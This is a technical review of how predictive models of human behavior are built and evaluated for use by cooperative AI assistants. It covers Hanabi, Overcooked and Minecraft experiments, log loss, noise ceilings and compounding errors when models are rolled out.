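# Evaluating predictive models of human behavior for use by AI systems

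## What human models are and how AI systems use them

A human model is a function that takes a situation and gives the probability of each action a person might take in it. AI assistants that work alongside people use human models to predict a person's next action, to train before working with real people, and to infer what a person is trying to do. Developers usually score a human model on how well it predicts recorded behavior, but an assistant can still get in people's way even when its model scores well.

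In the two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player holds five cards that only the other can see. The players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other colors and ranks, and try to play five suits in ascending order. A perfect game earns 25 points, and a third failed play reduces the score to zero. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on about 235,000 games from an online platform to predict people's moves. On games outside the training set, its most probable move matched the person's 63.63 percent of the time, a measure called action accuracy. They then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score, to train an assistant to score as high as possible with that network as its partner. Together, the assistant and the network averaged 23.19 points.

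The assistant did much worse with people. It averaged 16.73 points per game across 56 testers and 16.93 with the 14 who rated themselves experts. Those experts averaged 23.14, about six points more, when their anonymous partner was a human expert.

This result needs some care because fourteen games is a small sample (the standard error on 16.93 is 2.41) and a few zeros can lower the average a lot. Over all 56 testers, the assistant scored higher than the human experts, who averaged 14.54 with the same people, and beginners did much better with it than with an expert. In a later series, where experts knew which AI they had and played up to 20 games, they averaged 21.21 with it. So the assistant helped some people and hindered others, and no one could have told which from the 63.63 percent or the 23.19 points.

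### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation, and a human model is a policy meant to match a person's. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write it as $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$, the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ when their goal is $\theta$. In their experiments, a person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The blueprint is $\theta$, and more than $10^{400}$ blueprints are possible. When everybody knows the goal, as in Hanabi, $\theta$ can be omitted. The definition leaves out memory for simplicity, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with access to the history of the episode predicted their builders better than one without.

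The return of an episode is the total reward that the person and the assistant earn in it. Writing $\pi_R$ for the assistant's policy, the expected return is

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the two share at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A best response to a human model is an assistant policy that makes $J$ as large as possible with that model in the person's seat. It is the ideal partner for the model. Whether it suits the person depends on where the person and the model part ways, and the formula is silent on that. The Hanabi assistant was a best response, or as near to one as the training could get.

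Developers can also train an agent without building a human model by having it play with copies of itself, which is called self-play. Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games. In a cooperative game, it amounts to using an odd human model, because the agent learns to play as if its partner will act exactly as it does.

### Four uses

An assistant can predict a person's next action while the two work together. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant does this as part of a search. It tries a possible action, predicts what the person will do at the same moment, works out the resulting state, and repeats. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of physical collaboration, tested how much prediction helps a system that chooses among four candidate actions by simulating their consequences. The learned predictor came within 10 percent of the partner's true action 71.45 percent of the time. When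 random predictions replaced the learned ones, the system's task score fell from 0.503 to 0.397 on one challenge and from 0.435 to 0.365 on another, and it picked the right candidate about a quarter of the time, the rate expected by chance.

For this use, predictions must be accurate in the situations the assistant itself creates, and they must arrive in time. Tests on recorded data don't measure either. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a significant gap between predictors' accuracy on fixed datasets and driving performance. In a fixed dataset, other drivers' responses are already set. On the road, the predictor affects how the car drives, nearby drivers react, and the predictor must then forecast their reactions. The study also found that how much computation a predictor needs matters, because a slow forecast can arrive too late for the car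 to use.

Prediction can even make performance worse. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a robot and a simulated human doing household chores. When each model was told to name its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the predictions were often bad, the instruction came with extra text describing the partner's abilities, and no real person took part. Even with full knowledge of the house, the two Llama models got the type of the next action wrong more than half the time. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that an explicit forecast can only help.

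A second use of a human model is as a training partner for an assistant. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, treated a learned human model as part of the game environment, so that the assistant faced a single-player problem. This use is far more demanding, because an assistant in training tries many unusual actions, and the model has to respond to each roughly as a person would, even though the recordings contain few such situations. Hu and colleagues describe a failure in which the assistant finds an unusual action that happens to make the model play slightly better, adopts it, and then confuses real people with it. A few such errors in the model hardly affect its action accuracy, because these situations almost never occur in the recordings.

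Models also stand in for people in tests. A human proxy is a model that researchers train on held-out human data and then use as a test partner. Carroll and colleagues split their recorded games in two and fitted one model to each half, so that an assistant could train with one and be tested with the other. The equivalent for conversational assistants is a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person. A stand-in can get many individual moves wrong and still be useful, provided that tests with it rank assistants in the same order as tests with people would. Its mistakes should also differ from those of the model the assistant trained with, because otherwise an assistant can score well by exploiting the mistakes they share.

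The last use runs the model backwards, from actions to goals. If $P(\theta)$ is the assistant's initial belief about the goal, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_H(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

so every action shifts belief toward the goals under which the model calls that action likely. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built some walls too high. When the person broke one of the surplus blocks, the assistant removed the others. (Their assistant learns to make such inferences with a neural network, since nobody can run the formula over $10^{400}$ houses.) What counts here is how the predicted action changes with the goal. A model can be right about a thousand steps across the room that any goal would require and contribute nothing, and a model without $\theta$ among its inputs cannot do the job at all.

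### The main kinds of model

Behavior cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to reproduce recorded actions from the situations in which they were taken. Hu and colleagues trained their Hanabi network this way. Carroll and colleagues did the same on a much smaller scale, with about 16 recorded two-person games for each kitchen and a network of two layers of 64 units. Cloning's great attraction is that it assumes nothing about why people act as they do, so it can pick up habits and mistakes that no theory would suggest. However, it needs recordings from the same task, and it has little data to guide its predictions in situations unlike those recorded.

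Boltzmann rationality starts from the other end, with the reward. It assumes that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions,

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\beta G(\tau)\right)$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory, with later rewards again counting for less. The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At zero every trajectory is equally likely, at 1 an extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best trajectory takes nearly all the probability. The model needs no recordings of people, only the reward and the rules of the environment, so it carries over easily to new tasks. But it treats every departure from the best course as fresh noise.

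People's departures are often the same ones, day after day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, and for four days running the commuter takes route A. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for day five with high confidence. It has to, because once the goal and the current state are known, the formula makes past actions irrelevant to the next one. Their remedy is to apply the same assumption to whole policies:

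$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta J(\pi)\right)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$. In effect, the person picks a policy once and sticks to it, so each observed action is evidence about which policy they picked. Before any observation, the Boltzmann policy distribution gives more probability to policies that take route B. After four days of A, it gives most of the probability to policies that take A, so it predicts that the person will probably take A on day five.

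Before observing a person, Laidlaw and Dragan weight the possible policies with a Dirichlet distribution (parameter 0.2), which favors consistent people over random ones. If there are three routes and the reward is ignored, seeing someone take route A four times raises the probability that they take it a fifth time from one third to 4.2/4.6, or about 91 percent. Including the reward shifts some of that probability back toward B.

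Realistic tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes the state and a vector of random numbers as input. Each vector yields a different policy. Like Boltzmann rationality, the resulting distribution over policies requires the reward function but no prior recordings of people. It predicted how people played a cooking game nearly as well as a behavior clone did.

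The remaining approach combines imitation with planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, noticed that clones of expert players tend to play worse than the experts, probably because experts look ahead and clones do not. Their method, piKL, starts from a cloned policy $\tau$ (now a policy, no longer a trajectory), which they call the anchor, and looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

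$$u(\pi) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the anchor, given by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single decision, the solution is $P(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)$, where $Q(a)$ is the expected return of action $a$, as estimated by search. Suppose the clone assigns two moves probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and the second is worth one point more. The second move's probability is then about 22 percent with $\lambda = 10$, 40 percent with $\lambda = 1$, and 97 percent with $\lambda = 0.2$. If the anchor is uniform, and so contains no human data, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality over single actions, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a piKL model as the training partner for their Minecraft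 assistant.

### Overcooked

Much of the evidence on these models comes from a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built because existing test environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two players share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step, each player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact with whatever they are facing. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out, typically after 400 steps, or about a minute.

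The kitchen's layout decides what kind of coordination the players need. Carroll and colleagues used five:

- Cramped Room is so tight that the players constantly risk bumping into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, so they do best by dividing the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring is a loop that both must travel, which works only if they avoid meeting head-on.
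- In Forced Coordination neither player can serve a soup alone, so one has to hand over what the other needs.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is easy to miss, passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them all the way round.

Coordination Ring is the clearest example of an assistant getting in a person's way. Agents trained through self-play usually relied on players moving in one direction during a given part of the task. People had no such preference, and Carroll and colleagues observed the agents repeatedly colliding with them until the person gave way.

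The game takes little computing power to simulate, and recordings of people playing it exist, so a researcher can run nearly every test of a human model on it without recruiting anyone. This helps because games with people are hard to collect. Hu and colleagues paid their Hanabi testers with gift cards of 40 or 80 dollars and still could not gather enough games to find out which parts of their method mattered. Most evaluations therefore measure how well a model predicts recorded behavior outside its training data (predictive fit), how the model plays on its own, or how well an assistant scores with a human proxy. Each of these tests raises the question of what a good result shows about the help that real people will get.

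## Measuring how well a model predicts held-out behavior

Evaluators usually measure predictive fit first because it requires only a model of human behavior and recordings of people doing the task. At each step of a recording, the evaluator notes how much probability the model gave to the action the person took. The next prediction then starts from the next recorded situation, whatever the model predicted before, so the test cannot show how errors build up when the model acts on its own.

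### Dividing the recordings

The model must not be trained on the test recordings. Consecutive steps of a game are nearly identical, so if individual steps were split at random between training and testing, almost every test step would have a near-copy in the training data, and a model that had only memorized the games would score very well. Each episode should go entirely into training or entirely into testing. Carroll and colleagues split their Overcooked games before separating each one into its two players' records, so the two records of a game always stayed on the same side of the split.

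People have habits, so it also matters whether the same people appear in both the training and test data. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), a study of choices between two options, gave its neural networks a code for each participant's identity and tested them on further games by the same participants. That is the right test for an assistant that will learn about its user over time. An assistant for strangers should be tested on people absent from the training data, and an assistant that will work in new kitchens should be tested on new kitchens. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, judged their human models partly by the loss on kitchen layouts from the game Overcooked that were not in the training set.

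Results can differ greatly between these tests. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models of different sizes on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They tested eight of the models on new participants in the same experiments. Average log loss (a measure of error explained below) ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537, so size made little difference. On 18 new experiments, it ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best.

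The evaluator must also decide what the model gets as input. The history of the episode can reveal a person's habits and so makes prediction easier, so comparing a model that has the history with one that doesn't is partly comparing their inputs. This is easy to overlook with language models, because each can take in only a limited length of text. That limit cut off 39.6 percent of the trials for one of Oh and Gobet's model families and 2.5 percent for others, so they based their main comparisons on models with the same, longer limit. The inputs must also exclude anything the assistant could not yet know. In Overcooked, both players move at once, so the inputs must leave out the partner's action at the current step, even though the recording lists it beside the action to predict.

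A model with access to history can also score well by extrapolating from past choices. Several researchers suspected this of Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on the same psychology experiments. Oh and Gobet checked their own models by replacing the experimental materials and feedback with placeholders while leaving the past choices in place. The models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and fell below chance, so past choices alone could not explain their scores. A similar check makes sense for any model of human behavior that an assistant will use, because the assistant changes the person's situation, and a model that mostly repeats the person's recent actions will be slow to adjust its predictions.

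Once every step has a score, it is best to average within each episode and then across episodes, so that a few long episodes don't dominate the result. The error bars should come from the variation between episodes or between people, because steps within an episode are far from independent. Carroll and colleagues' recordings contain about 18,000 steps per kitchen, but these come from only about 16 games of 1,200 steps each. In the worst case, where every step of a game carries the same information, treating the steps as independent makes the error bars about 35 times too narrow (roughly the square root of 1,200).

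To compare two models, the evaluator should subtract one model's loss from the other's in each episode and put the error bar on the average difference. Some players are far more erratic than others, which makes each model's average loss uncertain. If one model is slightly better for almost every player, the differences will still show it.

### Log loss and action accuracy

Suppose there are $E$ episodes, and episode $e$ has $T_e$ steps. At step $t$ the person took action $a_{e,t}$ in state $s_{e,t}$, after history $h_{e,t}$. The log loss of a model $p$ is

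$$L = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{T_e}\sum_{t=1}^{T_e} -\log p(a_{e,t} \mid s_{e,t}, h_{e,t})$$

and its action accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{T_e}\sum_{t=1}^{T_e} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{e,t} = \arg\max_{a} p(a \mid s_{e,t}, h_{e,t})\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Log loss also goes by the name of cross-entropy, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that spreads its probability evenly over Overcooked's six actions has a log loss of $\log 6$, or 1.79. A log loss of 1.20 corresponds to a typical probability of about 30 percent for the action the person took ($e^{-1.20} \approx 0.30$, a geometric average).

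Log loss has a property that accuracy lacks. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Log loss is strictly proper. If a person's true action probabilities in some situation are $q$, a model that gives probabilities $p$ has an expected log loss of

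$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p)$$

Here $H(q)$, the entropy of $q$, measures how unpredictable the person is, and it is the same for every model. The KL divergence is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so a model minimizes its expected loss only when its probabilities are correct.

Accuracy is proper, but not strictly. Take a person who goes left around an obstacle 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent, with no pattern to it:

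| Model's probabilities (left / right) | Expected log loss | Expected accuracy | Average probability of the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 0.689 | 60% | 0.502 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.673 | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.984 | 60% | 0.580 |
| 99 / 1 | 1.848 | 60% | 0.598 |

All four models have the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which action gets the highest probability. Yet an assistant choosing whether to step into the right-hand passage would behave very differently with the last model than with the second. The score in the final column is not proper. It improves as the model becomes more overconfident, which is why Gneiting and Raftery reject it "despite its intuitive appeal".

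Most uses of a human model depend on the probabilities it assigns to actions. A simulated training partner samples its actions from them, and an assistant that infers a person's goal multiplies them together over many steps. Accuracy is a fair test when a planner uses only the most likely human action, as Carroll and colleagues' planning agents did to keep the computation manageable. Accuracy is also easier to explain, and there is little reason not to report it alongside a score for the probabilities.

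### Rare, confident mistakes

Log loss uses the logarithm of the predicted probability, so it rises sharply when a person takes an action to which the model assigned a very low probability. If that probability is 0.000001, the log loss for that step is 13.8. One such step in every 100 adds 0.138 to the mean log loss, about five times the gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Oh and Gobet tested on new participants. If the person takes even one action with a predicted probability of zero, the mean is infinite.

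Such a penalty is fair when the model has ruled out something that people really do, because an assistant that relies on the model will not anticipate that behavior. But recordings also contain slips of the finger, and one slip can outweigh hundreds of good predictions. Many evaluators therefore set a floor and score any lower probability as if it were equal to the floor. With a floor of 0.001, which Carroll and colleagues used, the same mistake on one step in 100 adds only 0.069, half as much.

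A probability floor most helps the models that are most often confidently wrong, so it can change a ranking. Evaluators should report the floor and apply the same one to every model. Raising one action's probability without lowering the others makes the probabilities sum to more than 1, and the guarantee about honest reporting then no longer holds exactly. Mixing 0.6 percent of a uniform guess into the model's predictions avoids this problem. With six possible actions, each then gets a probability of at least 0.001, and the score on a step that the model predicted well worsens by at most 0.006.

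The problem is worse when a language model supplies answers without probabilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) generated 150 responses for each of 300 human decisions and used the share that matched the person's choice as the probability. Every human choice appeared at least once, so no loss was infinite. But an action with a true probability of 0.001 would be missing from 150 independent samples about 86 percent of the time, and the loss would then be infinite if the person chose it.

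### The noise ceiling and completeness

Even a perfect model has an average log loss of 0.673 per decision when predicting the person at the obstacle. This is the entropy term in the formula above. Researchers call the best attainable performance the noise ceiling, although for log loss it is a floor because lower is better. When two models predict the same steps from the same inputs, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their losses reflects only their errors. But an evaluator needs the noise ceiling to judge how much a model can still improve.

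Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this into a ratio, the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

If a naive guess has a log loss of 1.79, the model 1.20 and the best attainable predictor 1.00, the model reduces the loss by 0.59 out of a possible 0.79, so it is about 75 percent complete.

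The ratio also works with other measures of error, and it can show that a model is nearly complete even when its error is large. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' cases, 179 students gave 8,906 answers stating the smallest sure payment they would take in place of each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, had a mean squared error of 67.38, against 103.81 for a naive guess of the lottery's average payout. A table that predicted the average training answer for each lottery had an error of 65.58. Prospect theory was therefore 95 percent complete, and almost all the remaining error came from different people giving different answers to the same question.

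In another case, they predicted which of three actions people would choose in simple games. The same model was about equally complete on two sets of games, at 68 and 67 percent, even though it was wrong 49 percent of the time on the first set and 44 percent on the second. The best attainable error rates also differed, at 41 and 34 percent. Similarly, a model may have a lower log loss in Cramped Room than in Forced Coordination only because people are more predictable in Cramped Room.

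The best attainable loss depends on the model's input, because behavior that looks random may be predictable with more information. Suppose half the people in a crowd always pass an obstacle on the left and half always pass on the right. Without a person's history, a model can do no better than chance, which gives a log loss of 0.693 nats per decision. A model given one earlier observation of that person can predict the next choice almost perfectly.

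The best attainable loss is hard to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues could use a lookup table because they had about 178 answers for each lottery. In Overcooked, the exact same arrangement of players, pots and onions seldom comes up often enough for a lookup table, so an evaluator has to use the best flexible model available instead. Oh and Gobet propose their language models for this purpose because the models all had similar scores on new participants, as if they had reached a limit. They also warn that the limit might come from the training method, and that their estimates haven't been validated for experiments unlike those in the training data.

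*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) introduced a model that predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, so Centaur's loss cannot have been the ceiling in those studies. Using a loss that falls short of the ceiling in its place makes every other model look more complete than it is. If the best attainable loss in the earlier example were 0.80, the model would be 60 percent complete instead of 75.

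A flexible model can also help identify where a simpler one fails. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) subtracted Centaur's loss from a simple theory's loss on every decision, then used a language model to improve the theory based on the decisions with a gap of at least 0.05. An evaluator of a human model can sort steps by the same kind of gap and check whether the largest gaps occur in the situations where the assistant will rely on the predictions.

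It is safer to rank models by log loss on the same steps and use completeness to interpret the result, because Gneiting and Raftery point out that ratios of this form are generally not proper, even when the score inside them is. The original definition of completeness also scores only the best-fitting member of a family of models. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this fitted completeness and proposes an alternative that accounts for how probable each member was under the theory. This distinction matters a lot for models like the Boltzmann policy distribution, which gives some probability to nearly every policy. An evaluator who has already seen a person's behavior could find a policy in the distribution that fits almost anyone, but an assistant has to predict the behavior before it happens.

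### When people mostly do nothing

The naive guess in the ratio needs as much thought as the ceiling, especially in tasks where people often wait. Suppose people do nothing on 60 percent of steps and otherwise choose evenly among five other actions. A model that ignores the situation entirely and always predicts 60 percent for doing nothing and 8 percent for each of the rest gets these scores:

| | Accuracy | Log loss |
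|---|---|---|
| Constant guess, all steps | 60% | 1.32 |
| Uniform guess over six actions, all steps | 17% | 1.79 |
| Constant guess, idle steps removed | 20% | 1.61 |
| Uniform guess over five actions, idle steps removed | 20% | 1.61 |

The constant guess looks far better than chance when all steps are scored, but it is exactly at chance once the idle steps are removed. If the best attainable loss were 1.00, the constant guess would be about 60 percent complete on all steps, with the uniform guess as the baseline.

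A better baseline is the constant guess, with probabilities set to how often people choose each action. *Random Exploration is Random* used a baseline of this kind for its two-option choices. Against the constant guess, the model with a log loss of 1.20 is only about 38 percent complete, compared with 75 percent against a uniform guess.

To remove idle steps properly, an evaluator drops every step on which the person did nothing, deletes the probability the model gave to doing nothing on the remaining steps, and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting score measures how well the model predicts what people do when they act, but no longer measures whether it can predict when they act. Timing also matters for an assistant, because a cook who pauses at a doorway may be waiting for the assistant to pass.

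Log loss splits into these two parts. In the example, the loss from predicting whether the person acts is 0.673 per step. The loss from predicting which action they take is 1.609, but only on the 40 percent of steps where they act, so it averages 0.644 per step. The total is 1.32. Reporting both parts keeps the information about timing without obscuring a model's failure to predict which action people take.

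### The Boltzmann policy distribution on recorded play

Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the Boltzmann policy distribution, a model in which people repeat their own deviations, on simulated people walking back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Each simulated person had a usual direction and took it between 50 and 100 percent of the time. The policy distribution predicted the most consistent ones especially well. It also beat Boltzmann rationality on those who chose a direction at random each time, because they always walked straight to their target. The policy distribution's predictions adjusted to this, while Boltzmann rationality still assigned some probability to their turning back.

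For data on real people, Laidlaw and Dragan used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs playing three Overcooked layouts: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The models had to predict each action as a game of about three minutes unfolded. To get predictions from the policy distribution, Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from it, had each play one episode, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the next action from the current state and everything before it. The transformer learned from these simulated players how much a player's earlier moves reveal about later ones.

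They compared the policy distribution with three other models: a behavior clone trained on a separate set of the human games, an agent trained by self-play, and Boltzmann rationality. On all three layouts, the self-play agent and Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing, while the policy distribution came close to the behavior clone. A version that assumed people act more randomly, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 instead of 0.2, did worse, which supports the idea that people are consistent. A network that started with random weights and learned by imitation during the test episode also did worse. Neither that network nor the policy distribution needed earlier human data, so using the reward evidently helped the policy distribution.

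The small gap in predictive performance between the policy distribution and the behavior clone is harder to interpret. The transformer had the whole history of the episode, while the clone used only features of the current state, so part of the policy distribution's success may come from its extra input. A clone given the same history would have been a stronger baseline. Laidlaw and Dragan also stopped training each clone when it played best with a copy of itself, which may not be when it predicted people best. The training and test games together came from only 12 to 16 pairs of players per layout.

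A more serious complication was that people did nothing on most steps in these recordings, an action labeled "stay". In an appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan tested a model that was given no information about the goal of the game. They generated random policies without a reward and trained a transformer to predict their actions in the same way as before. On all steps, this model rivaled both the behavior clone and the Boltzmann policy distribution in log loss and accuracy, because it consistently predicted "stay". When the "stay" steps were removed, its predictions were poor.

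Removing the idle steps also made Boltzmann rationality a better predictor, although the clone and the policy distribution still beat it. Its earlier failure to do better than random was therefore partly due to pauses, which are unlikely under a model of people making soup as efficiently as they can. The policy distribution passed this check, which makes its result more convincing. Its log loss was similar to the clone's, but its accuracy was slightly lower on the steps where people acted.

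Laidlaw and Dragan then tested whether the policy distribution could help train an assistant. They trained one assistant as a best response to each human model and paired each assistant with a human proxy instead of a real person. The assistant trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than the one trained with Boltzmann rationality, and its performance approached that of the one trained with the behavior clone. Giving the policy-distribution assistant a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference. This was surprising because the policy distribution is meant to learn from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that assistants with memory are harder to train.

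On Forced Coordination, the policy distribution did not produce a better assistant than the behavior clone did. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest this could be because the policy distribution was less accurate on steps other than "stay". This is plausible, since a wrong guess about the next handover can hold up both players in this layout, but they did not test it. Another possible explanation is that the proxy was itself a behavior clone, so the assistant that had trained with a clone was tested with a similar partner. The proxy had also learned from the same recordings used to compute the prediction scores, so the two tests were not independent evidence about people.

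## Running the model forward and alongside an assistant

When an evaluator scores a model on recorded play, the model returns to the recorded game after every step, so a mistake affects only that step. A model that serves as a training partner instead produces a rollout, an episode in which its own choices replace the recorded ones, so each mistake changes the situations it meets afterwards.

### Compounding errors

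Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of a serious error at each step, such as walking into a corner and staying there. On recorded data, it avoids serious errors on 98 percent of steps, however long the game is. In a rollout of 100 steps, its chance of avoiding them entirely is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 percent. Over the 400 steps of a typical Overcooked game, the chance is 0.03 percent. For 90 percent of those games to be free of serious errors, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 3,800 steps.

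The damage depends on whether the model can recover. Ross and Bagnell's result on imitation learning gives the worst case. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at step $t$, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. After a first departure at step $t$, the imitator can lose at most 1 on that step and on every later one, which makes $T - t + 1$ in all. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the average of the $\varepsilon_t$,

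$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t = \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 for an episode of 100 steps and 40 for one of 200, so doubling the length quadruples it. This upper limit assumes nothing about what the imitator does after leaving the demonstrator's path. If the imitator always recovers, so that each departure adds at most $u$ to the total, the limit is only $u\varepsilon T$, which grows in proportion to the length.

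The cloned cooks that Carroll and colleagues trained sometimes got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. This is a much worse error than going the wrong way round a counter, which loses only a few steps. The clones' only input was the current state, so their predictions stayed the same until the state changed. Carroll and colleagues added a hand-written rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. Evaluators should report such rules, because the log loss measures the network without them.

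A model with exactly the right probabilities after every possible history would also generate the right behavior. The two tests give different results only because models are imperfect, and small errors add up. If a model's log loss is 0.02 per step above the best attainable, the gap over 100 steps is 2, and a person's whole episode is typically about seven times less probable under the model than it should be ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The average loss doesn't show whether the model is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong at the few moments that decide how the game goes.

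### Copying the last action

If a person repeats their previous action 90 percent of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat is 90 percent accurate. If it assigns 90 percent to repeating and 2 percent to each of Overcooked's five other actions, its log loss is about 0.49, compared with 1.79 for a uniform guess. But it cannot predict when a new activity will begin. When the model runs on its own and always takes the most probable action, it repeats its first action forever. When it samples from its probabilities, it switches to random actions at random moments. Its runs of repeated actions last ten steps on average, as the person's do, but the cook may walk away before putting the third onion in the pot.

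An easy way to check for this is to separately score the steps where the person's action changed, since the copying model gets all of them wrong.

Something similar may have happened in Minecraft. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave their cloned builder the previous action as an input, its log loss on people building alone fell from 2.40 to 1.89. But when the model built alone, it completed 17 percent of the house in five minutes, compared with 22 percent for the version without that input. After 20 minutes both had built 71 percent, well behind people. The input greatly improved prediction but didn't make the model build faster, although the experiment doesn't show that copying was the reason.

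Psychologists distinguish between predictive performance, which is how well a model forecasts a person's next choice from that person's real history, and generative performance, which is how well it reproduces behavior when it runs on its own past choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) draws on Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) for an example much like the copying cook. A person chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off more often. Partway through, the better option becomes the worse one without warning. A model that merely repeats the last choice with some probability predicts most trials well, except at the switch. When it runs on its own choices, it doesn't respond to the reversal at all.

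### Comparing rollouts with people

To test generative performance, the evaluator starts the model where the recorded people started, samples an action from its probabilities, works out the consequences, and continues for as long as the people did. The evaluator also needs to report the sampling rule, because a model that always takes the most probable action can behave very differently from one that samples from the same probabilities. For this reason, *S1CogBench* (2026), a benchmark built from cognitive experiments, records a model's probabilities separately from the action it executes.

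Running a model in a two-player game requires a partner. A recorded partner doesn't work, because it can't react when the model does something new. Carroll and colleagues paired each clone with itself for 100 games. Most clones scored about as well as an average person in three of the five kitchens, but much lower in the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Scores alone are a weak comparison, since a model can serve the right number of soups in a way no person would. An evaluator should compare at least these:

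- how quickly the task progresses, for example the number of soups served by the end of each minute
- how often each action occurs, including doing nothing
- the order of choices, such as how long people keep doing the same thing and what they do after delivering a soup
- how much individuals differ from one another

The last of these is easy to miss because a model can have this flaw and still match the overall frequencies. In the crowd where half the people always pass obstacles on the left and the other half always pass on the right, the rollouts of a model without access to history match those frequencies exactly. But over ten obstacles, every real person keeps to one side, while only about 1 in 500 rollouts does. An assistant trained with this model would never learn that it can tell which side a person will take after watching them pass a single obstacle.

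People also differ from each other by chance, so the evaluator needs to know how large a mismatch to expect. One way to estimate this is to split the human games in half and make the same comparisons between the halves. With about 16 games per kitchen, the halves may differ a lot.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) ran both kinds of test on a task in which players gather information and then make a judgment. Its fitted model predicted held-out choices better than a baseline of simple frequencies for all 38 combinations of player and condition. Games simulated with the model also reproduced differences between players, who included people and language models. Simulated and actual losses correlated at 0.75 for gathering information and 0.95 for the final judgment. A high correlation means the model ranks the players roughly correctly, but its losses could still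 all be too high or too low.

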